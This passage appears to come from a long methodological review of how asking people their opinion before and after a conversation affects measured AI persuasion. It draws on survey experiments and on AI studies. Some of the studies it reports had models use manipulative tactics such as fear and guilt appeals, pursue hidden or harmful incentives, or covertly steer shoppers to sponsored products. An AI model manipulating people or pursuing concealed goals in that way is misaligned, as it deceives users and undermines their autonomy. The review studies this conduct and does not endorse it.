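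The model predicts that order makes no difference when every argument points the same way. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) describes this prediction for auditors, who revise their beliefs about a company's accounts as evidence comes in. In Ruth's case, each supporting argument removes a fixed fraction of the distance between her rating and 100, and the fractions left after each argument multiply to the same product in any order. Four arguments with a strength of 0.2 take her from 40 to about 75.

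The model is less clear about whether answering after each of those arguments slows her down. If she waits until the end and adds up their strengths, she adjusts once by 0.8 × 60 and reaches 88, so answering along the way would have lowered her final answer by 13 points. If she averages their strengths instead, she adjusts by 0.2 × 60 and reaches 52, so answering along the way would have raised it by 23. The evidence against Smith was also one-sided, and the slowdown there fits adding better than averaging. But the updating rule has no term for people's tendency to stick to an earlier answer, which may matter more when they have just defended that answer in writing.

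An AI trying to persuade someone usually argues for one side, but the conversation usually includes points for the other side too. A model may concede that the tax would hurt families with relatives abroad, and Ruth may raise objections of her own. Suppose two models make the same case for the tax and the same concession, as strong as in the example above. The first model concedes before it argues for the tax, and the second does the reverse. In a turn-by-turn study, the first would leave Ruth at 58 and the second at 42, so the first would appear to have persuaded her and the second to have put her off. In a post-only study, both would leave her at 50.

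## What the questions reveal to the participant and to the AI

When Ruth first sets the slider, she learns that the study is about the air fare tax. Ten minutes later, after a model has argued for the tax in four messages, she sees the same slider again. She can easily guess that the researchers want to know whether the model changed her mind. If the guess affects her answer, the result is a demand effect.

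Ruth might move the slider to be helpful. Psychologists have worried since the 1960s about such "good subjects", who try to confirm the hypothesis. But Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, point out that other participants may be indifferent, or may do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants. People in a persuasion study have an extra reason not to move the slider, because doing so means admitting that a chatbot changed their mind. These reactions can make the AI's influence look larger or smaller than it is. Subtracting the neutral group's answers may not remove the error, because people who chat about pets get no hint about which way to move the slider.

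The opening question is only one clue to the study's purpose. A model that argues hard for one side reveals much of that purpose by itself, so a post-only study can have demand effects too. The opening question adds to the bias only if it makes the purpose clearer or makes people care more about how their answer will look.

### Telling people the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether participants try to confirm what researchers expect. They repeated five political science experiments in online surveys of more than 12,000 people, and told some participants what the researchers expected. In one experiment, participants chose between news items from different outlets. Some had first read that the study was about whether people prefer outlets friendly to their own party. If participants wanted to oblige the researchers, this preference should have been stronger among those who had read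 about the study's purpose.

Without any help, 33% of participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another, but the treatment effects stayed about the same. They also stayed about the same when the researchers told some people to expect one result and others to expect the opposite.

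Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the payment increased one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. It made no detectable difference in samples from a survey company. Some people can evidently produce the result a researcher wants, but they don't seem to do so unless they are paid.

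These comparisons could miss demand effects among people who worked out the hypothesis on their own. Mummolo and Peterson therefore compared participants who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment with those who had guessed wrongly. In the next experiment they took, the treatment effect was 6 points larger among those who had guessed correctly, but this could be due to chance. If this difference were real and entirely due to demand, it would inflate the average effect by two or three points, from about 18 to 21. That would rarely change the conclusion of a political science experiment, but 3 points is more than a third of the 8-point effect in the air fare example.

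### Asking for a favour

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) measured how much participants change their behavior when told what researchers expect or want. It reports seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or investing it. Some participants read that the researchers expected people with these instructions to give more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected people to give less. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. With stronger wording, which began "You will do us a favor if", the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations. On a slider where ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, those gaps would be about 3 and 15 points.

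What people would do with no wish to please should lie somewhere between the two pushed groups. The same reasoning gives limits for a treatment effect:

lowest effect = treatment group pushed down − control group pushed up

highest effect = treatment group pushed up − control group pushed down

Suppose the persuasive group averages 60 and the neutral group 52, and the milder wording can shift each average up or down by as much as 1.5 points. The AI's effect is then between 5 points (58.5 − 53.5) and 11 points (61.5 − 50.5), so the AI persuaded people. If the stronger wording can shift each average by as much as 7.5 points, the range is −7 to 23 points, and the study can't show that the AI persuaded anyone.

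De Quidt and colleagues consider the milder wording enough for most studies, because stating an expectation probably tells participants more than they would infer from the design. They applied both versions to a task in which people pressed keys for ten minutes, with or without pay for each point. The bounds on the effect of pay were 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations with the milder wording and 0.23 to 1.21 with the stronger wording.

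In another experiment, people did a task that involved sharing or investing money, once normally and once after the researchers asked them, as a favour, to change their choices in a particular direction. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% defied the request by moving the other way. Defiance may be more common when complying means conceding an argument.

Later studies also suggest that demand effects are usually small. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) imitated dishonest researchers by pushing the two groups they were comparing in opposite directions. This never eliminated or reversed an effect, either in a laboratory or on two recruitment websites. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* gave explicit hints to some of its 2,254 participants and found no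 evidence of demand effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

However, Winichakul and colleagues produced false positives when they tested for precise null effects in larger online samples. AI studies can be large enough to detect differences of less than a point. In studies that large, a small demand effect could make a model with no influence appear to have some.

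### From a short text to a conversation

The participants in these experiments mostly read a paragraph or two and made a choice, and many didn't read closely. Mummolo and Peterson found that a sizeable share couldn't identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the objection that demand effects failed to appear because participants weren't paying attention.

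Inattention protects less in a conversation, because participants have to read the model's messages to reply. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could collect their fee after two turns, but conversations with the persuasive models averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

Ruth can also guess the study's purpose more easily than a participant in a survey experiment, who sees one version of a text and has to imagine what the others say. She only has to notice that the model keeps arguing for the tax. Mummolo and Peterson also argue that online surveys reduce demand effects because participants never meet a researcher whose tone might reveal the study's purpose. A chatbot reintroduces a conversational partner. It may thank Ruth for her honesty and ask whether she now agrees, and she may move the slider out of politeness.

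De Quidt and colleagues found that people responded to demand about as much when their choices were hypothetical as when they were real. So although the economic tasks often involved real money and a slider rating costs nothing, people may not oblige much more readily on a slider.

Direct tests of demand effects in AI persuasion are hard to find. The nearest is probably *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which tested warnings. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans rated a political issue, talked with a model that tried to change their view, and rated the issue again. Some first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in ratings by about 48%. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for.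 Their ratings changed by 3.5 points less than those of people who got no warning, compared with 3.2 points less for people who got only the general warning, and the difference between the two warnings was not significant.

Ratings moved less when participants were told the model's aim. If participants were mostly trying to please the researchers, knowing the aim should have made their ratings move more, so this is some evidence that trying to please wasn't the main source of measured persuasion. It doesn't rule out demand effects, because the warning implies that a sensible person will resist, and some participants may have changed their ratings less to look sensible. Everyone also gave an opening rating, so the experiments can't show whether asking for it made the purpose more obvious.

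Other AI studies have reduced demand effects without measuring them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) recorded which products people chose while shopping. When models promoted sponsored products, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. Most didn't notice the persuasion, so they were unlikely to be playing along with it. The result shows that AI influence can be large where demand effects are implausible, but it doesn't estimate demand effects in slider ratings.

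In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They also avoided asking participants which they thought it was, because most had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

Researchers can also ask people at the end what they think the study was about, as *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) does in an experiment on AI-assisted writing. The answers are useful, but in a persuasion study, excluding everyone who guessed correctly would leave groups that are no longer comparable, because people who heard one-sided arguments will guess correctly more often than people who talked about pets.

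### When the AI reads the answers

Some studies also send the participant's answers to the AI. Ruth's answer of 40 then changes what the AI does, even if answering has no effect on her.

The best-known example is an earlier experiment by the team behind *Just the Facts*, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then gave the model the rating and the written reasons, and told it to persuade the person out of the belief. The reasons served as the first message of the conversation, which lasted three rounds and about eight minutes.

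In the first experiment, confidence fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. Follow-ups of the first experiment found no significant rebound after ten days or two months.

The opening answers set the topic, supplied the claims for the model to rebut and provided the baseline. They also determined who was included in the analysis, which left out people whose first rating was below 50. A version without these answers would test a different intervention, because the model would have to argue against a theory the person might not hold, without information about the person's evidence. Costello and colleagues expected that to work poorly, since believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence and a standard rebuttal may not address it.

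If the post-only version had a smaller effect, nobody could tell whether the opening questions had made people more receptive or had given the model more information. The post-only version also isn't always closer to ordinary use. People often tell a chatbot what they think and why, and a chatbot that remembers past conversations may already have that information.

### Collecting an answer and withholding it

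Researchers can separate the two explanations by asking participants for their answers and passing a random half of them to the model. A third group answers no questions before the conversation. The figures below are invented, and each effect is measured against a neutral group that answered the same questions.

| Participant answers first | Model receives the answer | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
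| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 9 |
| Yes | Yes | 12 |

Answering lowers the effect by 1 point, from 10 to 9, and informing the model raises it by 3, from 9 to 12. Researchers who compared only the top and bottom rows would find a 2-point increase and might conclude that the opening question makes people easier to persuade, although answering it makes them slightly harder to persuade.

The separation won't be perfect, because participants may repeat their reasons in the first message even if researchers withhold them from the model. The comparison therefore measures the effect of giving the model those reasons from the start. Participants in both halves should also read the same instructions, or some will assume that the model has seen their answer and others will not. In the conspiracy experiment, the model would still need the topic, so researchers could withhold only the rating and the reasons.

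Hackenburg and colleagues ran the withholding part of this design. In their first study, they gave the model the participant's opening rating and written explanation in only a random subset of conversations. The later studies tested more elaborate methods that also used details such as age and party. Across all the methods, personalising the arguments increased persuasion by 0.43 points, and no single method added more than 1 point. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so passing on the answers explains little of the effect in these studies. Passing them on could matter more for conspiracy theories, where people's reasons are less predictable than their reasons for opposing a tax.

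*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports less consistent results from an experiment before Poland's 2025 presidential election. A model arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, and the effect was 5.2 points weaker when the model didn't personalise its arguments. But personalisation made no significant difference to which candidate people said they would choose. Two other altered versions of the model also had weaker estimated effects on his supporters' stated likelihood of voting. All three versions were compared with the same group, which talked to the standard model, so an unusually high result in that group could have made all three look worse.

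An opening answer can change the treatment even if the model never sees it. In Orchinik and Rand's study, the model argued for a position if the participant's first rating was below 40 and against it if the rating was above 60, with the side chosen at random in between. Withholding the rating from the model wouldn't separate the effect of answering the question from the effect of the model knowing the answer, because the model could still infer roughly where the participant stands from its instructions.

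Participants' answers can also shape a model through its training. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 rated conversations to train a system that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, then had chatbots send the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. If some rating changes in the training data came from people trying to oblige, the system would favour replies that encourage this as well as replies that change minds.

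## Direct comparisons of asking once and asking twice

Researchers can measure the effect of an opening question by randomly choosing who answers it. Psychologists began doing this in the 1940s, and political scientists have since repeated the test with thousands of participants.

### Solomon's four groups

The psychologist Richard Solomon set out the standard design in *An Extension of Control Group Design* (1949). He was concerned about experiments that tested people before a treatment (the pretest) and again afterwards. An ordinary control group can't reveal whether the pretest changed how people respond to the treatment, so Solomon added two groups that skipped the pretest. Applied to the air fare example, with the invented figures used earlier, his design looks like this:

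| Opening question | Conversation | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Persuasive | 60 |
| Yes | Neutral | 52 |
| No | Persuasive | 60 |
| No | Neutral | 49 |

The comparison Solomon wanted is the difference between the AI's effect with the opening question and its effect without it:

(60 − 52) − (60 − 49) = −3

This is *R*(1) − *R*(0) in the earlier notation. Psychologists use the term "pretest sensitization" when a pretest makes people more or less responsive to the treatment. In this example, the pretest makes them less responsive.

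The design needs a very large sample because it compares two differences, and each of the four averages involved adds noise. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, and an opening question reduces a true effect of 8 points to 6.4. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the comparison is about 1.8 points, larger than the 1.6-point difference being tested. The study would find a significant difference only about 14% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 21,000 people in total.

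Early experiments on attitudes were far smaller than that, and their results conflict. In *Pretest-Treatment Interaction Effects in Attitudinal Studies* (1959), Robert Lana tested attitudes to vivisection and found no reliable sensitization. He later reported in *Inhibitory Effects of a Pretest on Opinion Change* (1966) that a pretest could reduce opinion change. In *Reactive Effects of Pretesting in Attitude Research* (1970), Rosnow and Suls found that a pretest strengthened the effect of a persuasive message on people who had volunteered for research and weakened it on people who had not.

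Willson and Putnam (1982) combined 32 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Pretest Sensitization Effects in Experimental Design*. On average, people who had taken a pretest scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the final measure than people who had not. On a slider with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a difference of 5.5 points.

The 0.22 figure is an average difference in final scores. Such a difference can arise without any bias in the treatment effect, so the figure does not measure sensitization in Solomon's sense, despite the paper's title. Some of the studies also tested knowledge, and people tend to do better on a test they have taken before. The figure is good evidence that pretests can change later answers, but researchers can't use it to correct an estimate of persuasion.

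### Six experiments that found no difference

Political scientists long preferred to ask their main question only once because they feared that people would stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested whether this fear was justified in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*. They ran six survey experiments, two with students and four with online volunteers, and compared designs that asked once with designs that asked twice.

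Some of the repeated designs were pre-post designs. Others were within-subject designs, in which everyone receives both versions of the treatment and answers after each. For example, one experiment asked people whether they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order.

Across the six experiments, Clifford and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects estimated with the two kinds of design, but the repeated designs were much more precise. Jordan and colleagues, summarising the earlier results, report that a post-only study needs about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A repeated design needs 200 to 600, depending on how closely the two answers correlate.

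Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalysed data from 453 people in the welfare experiment. Using only each person's first answer, the change of wording shifted support by 0.289 points on a three-point scale, with a standard error of 0.070. Using both answers, the shift was 0.278 points, with a standard error of 0.033. Adding the second question barely changed the estimate and improved precision about as much as recruiting four times as many people would have.

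Clifford and colleagues also argued that even people who want to be consistent will find it hard if they can't remember their first answer. In an experiment that asked 965 students about genetically modified organisms, about 40% gave a different answer the second time, and many of them said their opinion had not changed.

The paper advised researchers to use repeated designs "whenever possible". Within four years, 83 peer-reviewed studies had cited it to justify asking people more than once.

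But the six experiments that found no significant difference could easily have missed a moderate one. Together they had roughly 8,000 participants, spread over different topics and designs, well short of the 21,000 in the calculation above. They could rule out a drastic distortion more easily than a loss of a fifth.

### A larger test

In the summer of 2024, Jordan and colleagues repeated four of the six experiments and added two new ones, with 13,163 adults in the United States. Every participant took part in all six, with an opening question in four chosen at random and no opening question in the other two.

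Three of the experiments gave people information or arguments. Two were those on foreign aid and drug imports mentioned earlier, and the third gave people either a favourable or unfavourable message about genetically modified organisms. In all three, people in the repeated design answered the same question before and after the text, as in most AI persuasion studies.

The other three used a within-subject design and changed the wording of the question. They compared "welfare" with "assistance to the poor", affirmative action for women with affirmative action for racial minorities, and an opioid addiction clinic two miles away with one a quarter of a mile away.

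The next table gives the change in the measured effect when people answered twice instead of once. The columns are three companies' survey panels.

| Experiment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | −26% | −39% | −12% |
| Drug imports | −56% | −25% | −30% |
| Genetically modified organisms | −20% | −10% | −14% |
| Help for the poor | −21% | −33% | −20% |
| Affirmative action | −17% | −43% | −15% |
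| Opioid clinic | −11% | +77% | +8% |

The effect shrank in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Few of the reductions were statistically significant on their own, as one would expect if the true reduction is moderate and each experiment is too small to detect it. Jordan and colleagues pooled all 18 comparisons in a February 2025 manuscript and found an average reduction of 20.0% (95% confidence interval: 11.5% to 28.5%).

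The clear exception is the opioid clinic experiment on Prolific. Placing the clinic further away raised support by 7.1 points out of 100 when people answered once and by 12.6 when they answered twice. The p-value for this difference was 0.004, but it may be due to chance, since 18 independent comparisons would have about a 7% chance of producing at least one result that extreme even if repetition never had any effect. The average reduction in the wording experiments is 22.7% without this experiment and 14.9% with it. The manuscript's discussion of the pooled results attributes the outlier to the prescription drug experiment, but its own table and its description of the clinic experiment show that this is an error.

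The three experiments that tested information or arguments are more relevant to AI studies. In all nine comparisons, the measured effect was smaller when people were asked twice, by 21% on average, although only three of the reductions were individually significant. With a reduction of that average size, an AI that truly moved people 10 points would appear to move them about 8.

The precision gains were as large as Clifford and colleagues had found. With equal sample sizes, the repeated designs cut the standard error by a median of 49%. The reduction was larger in the wording experiments (58%) than in the others (41%), and it was never below 31%.

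The type of participant made little difference. AmeriSpeak recruits people by random sampling, and its typical participant had taken two surveys in the past month. Prolific and Lucid use volunteers, and the typical Prolific participant had taken dozens. The average reduction was 22% on AmeriSpeak, 15% on Prolific and 16% on Lucid, but these differences were not significant. Within each panel, people who took many surveys reacted much like people who took few. If a pretest made volunteers more responsive, as Rosnow and Suls found, the effects on Prolific and Lucid should have grown.

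Opening questions could distort answers somewhat more than these comparisons suggest, because the experiment isolates the effect of an earlier question about the same issue. Someone who skipped the opening question about foreign aid had still answered opening questions about four other issues. If answering those made people more guarded in general, or taught them that the survey repeated its questions, it would have influenced answers in both designs, and the comparison would not show it.

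The *American Political Science Review* published the study in 2026 as *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*. Liu and Zhang give the published estimate as roughly 20%, so the main result held after revision. The recommendation became slightly more cautious. The February 2025 manuscript favoured repeated designs in "most research applications", while the revised abstract favours them in "many practical research applications".

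### The gap between the questions

Researchers often put the two questions as far apart as they can, hoping that people will forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues tested this by randomly varying the number of survey items between the two questions, from zero to about 20. They used the other experiments and some questions about American football as filler.

More filler between the two questions did not reduce the bias. Each extra item was associated with a drop in the measured effect of about 1.4% of the average. Jordan and colleagues consider this negligible, but over ten items it would come to 14%, which is not trivial compared with an overall reduction of 20%. They also note that people with a long gap had seen other repeated questions in between, which may have changed how they answered, so unrelated filler might not have the same effect.

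Most participants finished the whole survey in five to ten minutes, so the experiment did not test gaps of days or weeks. People can probably remember an answer for ten minutes whatever they do in between, as the experiment by Perini and colleagues suggested, so a ten-minute AI conversation is unlikely to make them forget where they put the slider.

### Who remembers the first answer

If people move their second answer closer to their first to stay consistent, the bias should be largest among those who remember their first answer. *Data Collected for the Study of Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* describes critics' concern that memory biases repeated measurements, but notes that there is little evidence on the size of the effect within a single survey.

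Jordan and colleagues approached the question indirectly by asking people in the repeated design whether their view had changed since the first question. They did this in the three experiments with information or arguments. About 70% of people had given the same answer twice, and most of them said their view had not changed. Among the 30% whose answer had changed, half said it had stayed about the same, and another 11% reported a change in the opposite direction from the actual one.

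They then split the sample by whether people had described their change correctly. The effect was 54% smaller than in the post-only design among people who were right, and 2% smaller among people who were wrong. At first sight, this is strong evidence for the consistency explanation, because the bias seems to occur almost entirely among people who are aware of their earlier answer.

However, Jordan and colleagues warn against treating the result as conclusive. They waited until after the treatment to ask people whether they had changed, and the treatment affected who answered correctly. Most people in the control group hadn't changed, so "about the same" was usually the right answer. More people in the treatment group had changed, and more were wrong about it (34%, compared with 29% in the control group). Splitting people by accuracy therefore partly undoes the random assignment.

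Analysing only the people who correctly describe how their beliefs changed can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that an AI talks to 100 people and moves 40 of them by 20 points each, an average effect of 8 points. Nobody in the control group moves, and the opening question has no influence on anyone. Of the 40 who moved, 24 don't notice. The people who describe their change correctly are the 60 who didn't move and the 16 who noticed that they had. Their average change is 16 × 20 / 76, or 4.2 points. A researcher who analysed only this group would wrongly conclude that the opening question had cut the effect almost in half.

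There is a hint of the same problem in the real figures. About 68% of people were right and 32% were wrong, so reductions of 54% and 2% should average about 37%, but the reduction across the same three experiments was 21%. Differences in how the analysis weighted each experiment may explain some of the gap, though one would also expect a gap if the treatment had sorted people into the two groups. The split is compatible with a wish for consistency but can't show how strong that wish is.

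Jordan and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate consistency from demand effects or from the first question drawing attention to the topic. Some of these may work in opposite directions, so the 20% could be the net result of larger effects that partly cancel.

### An invitation to revise

Two survey experiments by McDonald and Hanmer found the opposite pattern. They tested arguments for and against policies, a subject closer to AI persuasion than changes in wording are. The results supported what McDonald and Hanmer call the "opportunity to revise" hypothesis, under which asking again gives people a chance to update their attitude, so effects should be larger when the same people answer repeatedly. The competing opinion anchor hypothesis is that people stick to their first answer.

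This could happen because people interpret a question differently when they have already answered it once. If Ruth answers only after the conversation, she may report her general feeling about the tax, which she mostly formed years ago. If she has already reported that feeling, she may take the second question to be about what she thinks *now* and give more weight to what she has just heard. Her second answer could then measure the argument's effect more accurately than a single answer would, or it could exaggerate the effect because she thinks she is expected to update.

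The evidence for shrinkage is broader, coming from six experiments on three panels, and nearly all the comparisons point the same way. McDonald and Hanmer's result still matters because it shows that shrinkage is not inevitable and that the direction may depend on the type of treatment. People who read an argument have a reason to revise their answer, so they can do so without feeling inconsistent. They have no such reason when the wording changes from "welfare" to "assistance to the poor", and those who notice that the two questions are about much the same thing may feel they ought to answer both alike.

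### Why the authors still recommend asking twice

Jordan and colleagues found a bias but, like Clifford and colleagues, still recommend within-subject designs. They argue that most survey researchers want to know whether a treatment has an effect and in which direction. A design that shrinks the measured effect by a fifth but halves the noise is more likely to show this. Even when the size of the effect matters, the more precise estimate will usually be closer to the true value. Liu and Zhang also endorse within-subject designs, provided that researchers report how much carryover from the first treatment their conclusions could withstand.

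Jordan and colleagues make two exceptions. One is a study that aims to measure an effect's exact size, when the sample is large and the effect is probably strong. The other is a study on a very sensitive topic, where answering once may make people more anxious about how their second answer will look.

The first exception describes some AI evaluations well. A developer that compares a model's influence with a threshold needs to know the size of the effect, not just whether there is one. AI studies can also be very large, and conversations with persuasive models move opinion by several points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had 76,977 participants. In a study like that, random noise is already small, so a bias of a fifth would be the larger error. In a small pilot study that compares two prompts, noise is the larger problem, and asking twice would probably be better.

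### From a survey to a conversation

No well-known experiment on AI conversations randomises when and how often participants are asked their beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues, Costello and colleagues, and Orchinik and Rand all asked every participant in their studies for a rating before the conversation.

Applying the 20% figure to these studies therefore means assuming that people react to an opening question in a conversation as they do in a short survey, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

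In the survey experiments, the treatment was a few words or a short text that took seconds to read, whereas Ruth spends ten minutes with a model that can respond to her objections. The bias could be smaller in her case, because she might hear so many good arguments that her first answer no longer matters. It could also be larger, because each exchange might give her another chance to defend that answer.

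AI studies also tend to ask for more at the start. Participants in Jordan and colleagues' experiments chose an answer from a short list, while some AI studies also ask for a written explanation. Asking related questions first could also affect the results, as it might have in the Kenyan experiment on land rights. Christiani, Kelly and Morgan, in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*, raise the same concern about blunt questions on race, which could push the measured effect towards zero. Similarly, opening a survey about air fares with several questions on climate change could reduce the measured effect of an AI that argues from emissions.

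The answer format is another difference, because a slider can record small shifts that a short list of options would hide.

Apart from the question about perceived change, the survey experiments by Jordan and colleagues asked about each issue at most twice. They therefore don't estimate the effect of asking after every turn, which would have Ruth answer six times. The nearest evidence is still Yearsley and Pothos's murder-case study.

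A direct test would use Solomon's four-group design in an AI study, with a random half of the participants skipping the first belief question and going straight into the conversation. Under the assumptions in the earlier calculation, detecting a loss of one fifth would take about 21,000 people, just over a quarter of the number Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

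## How current AI persuasion and manipulation studies ask, and what that does to their results

Until someone runs that test, readers can best judge how far asking distorts a published result by looking at when the researchers asked and how they calculated the result. The calculation can matter as much as the number of questions. Subtracting the control group's average removes changes common to both groups, but odds ratios, percentage reductions and averages of absolute changes don't.

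In all five studies below, every participant rated a belief before the conversation, so none of the studies can show how its own questions affected the results. Judgements here about whether reactivity raised or lowered a result are inferences from the survey and laboratory experiments described earlier.

### Comparing final opinions

Hackenburg and colleagues used the simplest calculation in their study of political opinions. They compared the average final ratings of people who had a persuasive conversation with those of people who didn't. Both groups answered the same questions at the same points, so regression to the mean and shared reactivity cancel out, and the only distortion left is the interaction, *R*(1) − *R*(0).

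The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Reactivity probably made this figure too low, because it was mainly the people the model persuaded who had to contradict an earlier answer. If reactivity reduced the effect by 20%, the average in the survey experiments by Jordan and colleagues, the true effect would be about 11.8 points. The ends of their confidence interval would give 10.6 and 13.1. These estimates illustrate the possible size of the bias, but they aren't a correction, because a nine-minute conversation may not lose the same share of its effect as a short text.

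Among participants who initially disagreed with the model's position, the average effect was 15.2 points. They could move toward that position only by moving away from the answer they had just given, so a wish to be consistent should have held them back more than others. The 15.2-point estimate may therefore be further below the true value than the 9.4-point estimate is.

Comparisons between treatments are safer. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, which made it 41% more persuasive. If giving a first rating reduced both effects by a fifth, the true gap would be about 3.7 points and the advantage would still be 41%. But it may have reduced the conversation's effect more, because people in a conversation can defend their first answer in every reply, while people reading a message don't reply. The real advantage of conversation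 could therefore be larger.

In the same study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. Reactivity may have raised this figure, because stating a new opinion may help people keep it.

The conspiracy and petition studies also compare groups that answered alike, so similar reasoning applies to their main results.

### Counting people who cross a line

Akbulut and colleagues also asked everyone before and after, but they don't report an average shift. Their nine studies, with 10,101 participants, covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Two groups talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. For one group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other, they gave it a hidden goal but no tactics. The control group read one-sided information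 cards.

The researchers then counted how many people crossed a threshold that depended on their first answer. If Ruth starts at 40 and the model argues for the air fare tax, she has "flipped" her belief once she passes 50. If she starts at 60, she already agrees with the model, and she has "strengthened" her belief only if she reaches at least 80, half of the remaining distance to 100. People who start at exactly 50 can only be counted as strengthening.

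The table gives the odds ratios for both outcomes, compared with reading the cards.

| Subject | Strengthened, with tactics | Strengthened, goal only | Flipped, with tactics | Flipped, goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 | 1.39 | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Finance | 4.76 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Health | 1.04 | 0.73 | 1.42 | 0.79 |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who don't. In public policy, 232 people flipped and 276 didn't after talking with a model that had only a goal. After reading the cards, 174 flipped and 379 didn't. The odds of flipping were 0.84 and 0.46, a ratio of 1.83. All the ratios for public policy and finance are reliably above 1, so the model did better than the cards. In health, the model reliably did better only at flipping beliefs, and only when it used manipulative tactics. Without those tactics, it strengthened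 fewer beliefs than the cards did.

Akbulut and colleagues can't drop the first question, because they need it to identify who flipped. The model's side is assigned at random, so a study that asked only afterwards could compare the final ratings of people the model pushed in opposite directions. That would measure the average shift, but it wouldn't show which people flipped.

Counting people who cross the midpoint also counts accidental movement. Someone who starts at 48 can flip by moving 3 points, which a careless answer can do, while someone who starts at 10 has to move 41. Regression to the mean adds flips in every group, and using an odds ratio doesn't remove their effect. Suppose the AI really flips 40% of people and the cards flip 20%, an odds ratio of 2.7. If a tenth of the remaining people in each group cross the midpoint by accident, the shares become 46% and 28%, and the odds ratio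 falls to 2.2.

Accidental flips are probably most common in finance and health, where the questions were about investment funds and food supplements the researchers had invented. Participants had just read a short description of them, so many must have made up their first answer on the spot. Among control participants who could flip, 46% did so in health, 35% in finance and 31% in public policy. The health cards may also have been more convincing because they were written as reviews by people in a focus group.

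A wish to be consistent also affects a count differently from an average. Suppose the model moves someone's belief from 60 to 84, and their answer is 80% current belief and 20% first answer, as in the earlier example. They answer 79, just below the cutoff of 80, and aren't counted as strengthened. If the model had moved them to 95, they would have answered 88 and been counted anyway. Anchoring therefore changes the count only through people near a cutoff, so a small bias in the ratings could have a large or a negligible effect on the count, depending on how many people are near one.

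The control group read arguments on cards, so some of its members also had a first answer to defend, but this doesn't remove the bias from the comparison. If anchoring reduces the average shift in each group by a fifth, it also reduces the difference between the groups by a fifth.

The ratings also affect the behavioural results. In public policy, participants could sign a petition, and the researchers always offered the one that matched the final rating. Someone the model had moved from 30 to 45 therefore saw a petition against the model's side. The odds ratio for signing, compared with the cards, was 1.34 with manipulative tactics and 1.25 without them.

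Akbulut and colleagues discuss several limitations, such as the artificial setting and the restriction to text, but not the effect of their questions. Asking people their beliefs beforehand probably lowered the odds ratios for flipped beliefs, since people had to contradict an earlier answer to flip. Demand effects may have been weaker than in an openly political study, at least in finance and health, where participants thought they were testing a new product.

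### Change in any direction

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom choose a topic and a question for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for instance that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again. The model had a harmful hidden incentive in two of the six conditions, a beneficial hidden incentive in two, and no hidden incentive in the other two.

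Shen and colleagues found that beliefs changed by 15.7 points on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because Shen and colleagues averaged the size of each change and ignored its direction. A change from 40 to 50 and a change from 50 to 40 both count as 10 points. The average also includes all six conditions, even those in which the model had no hidden incentive.

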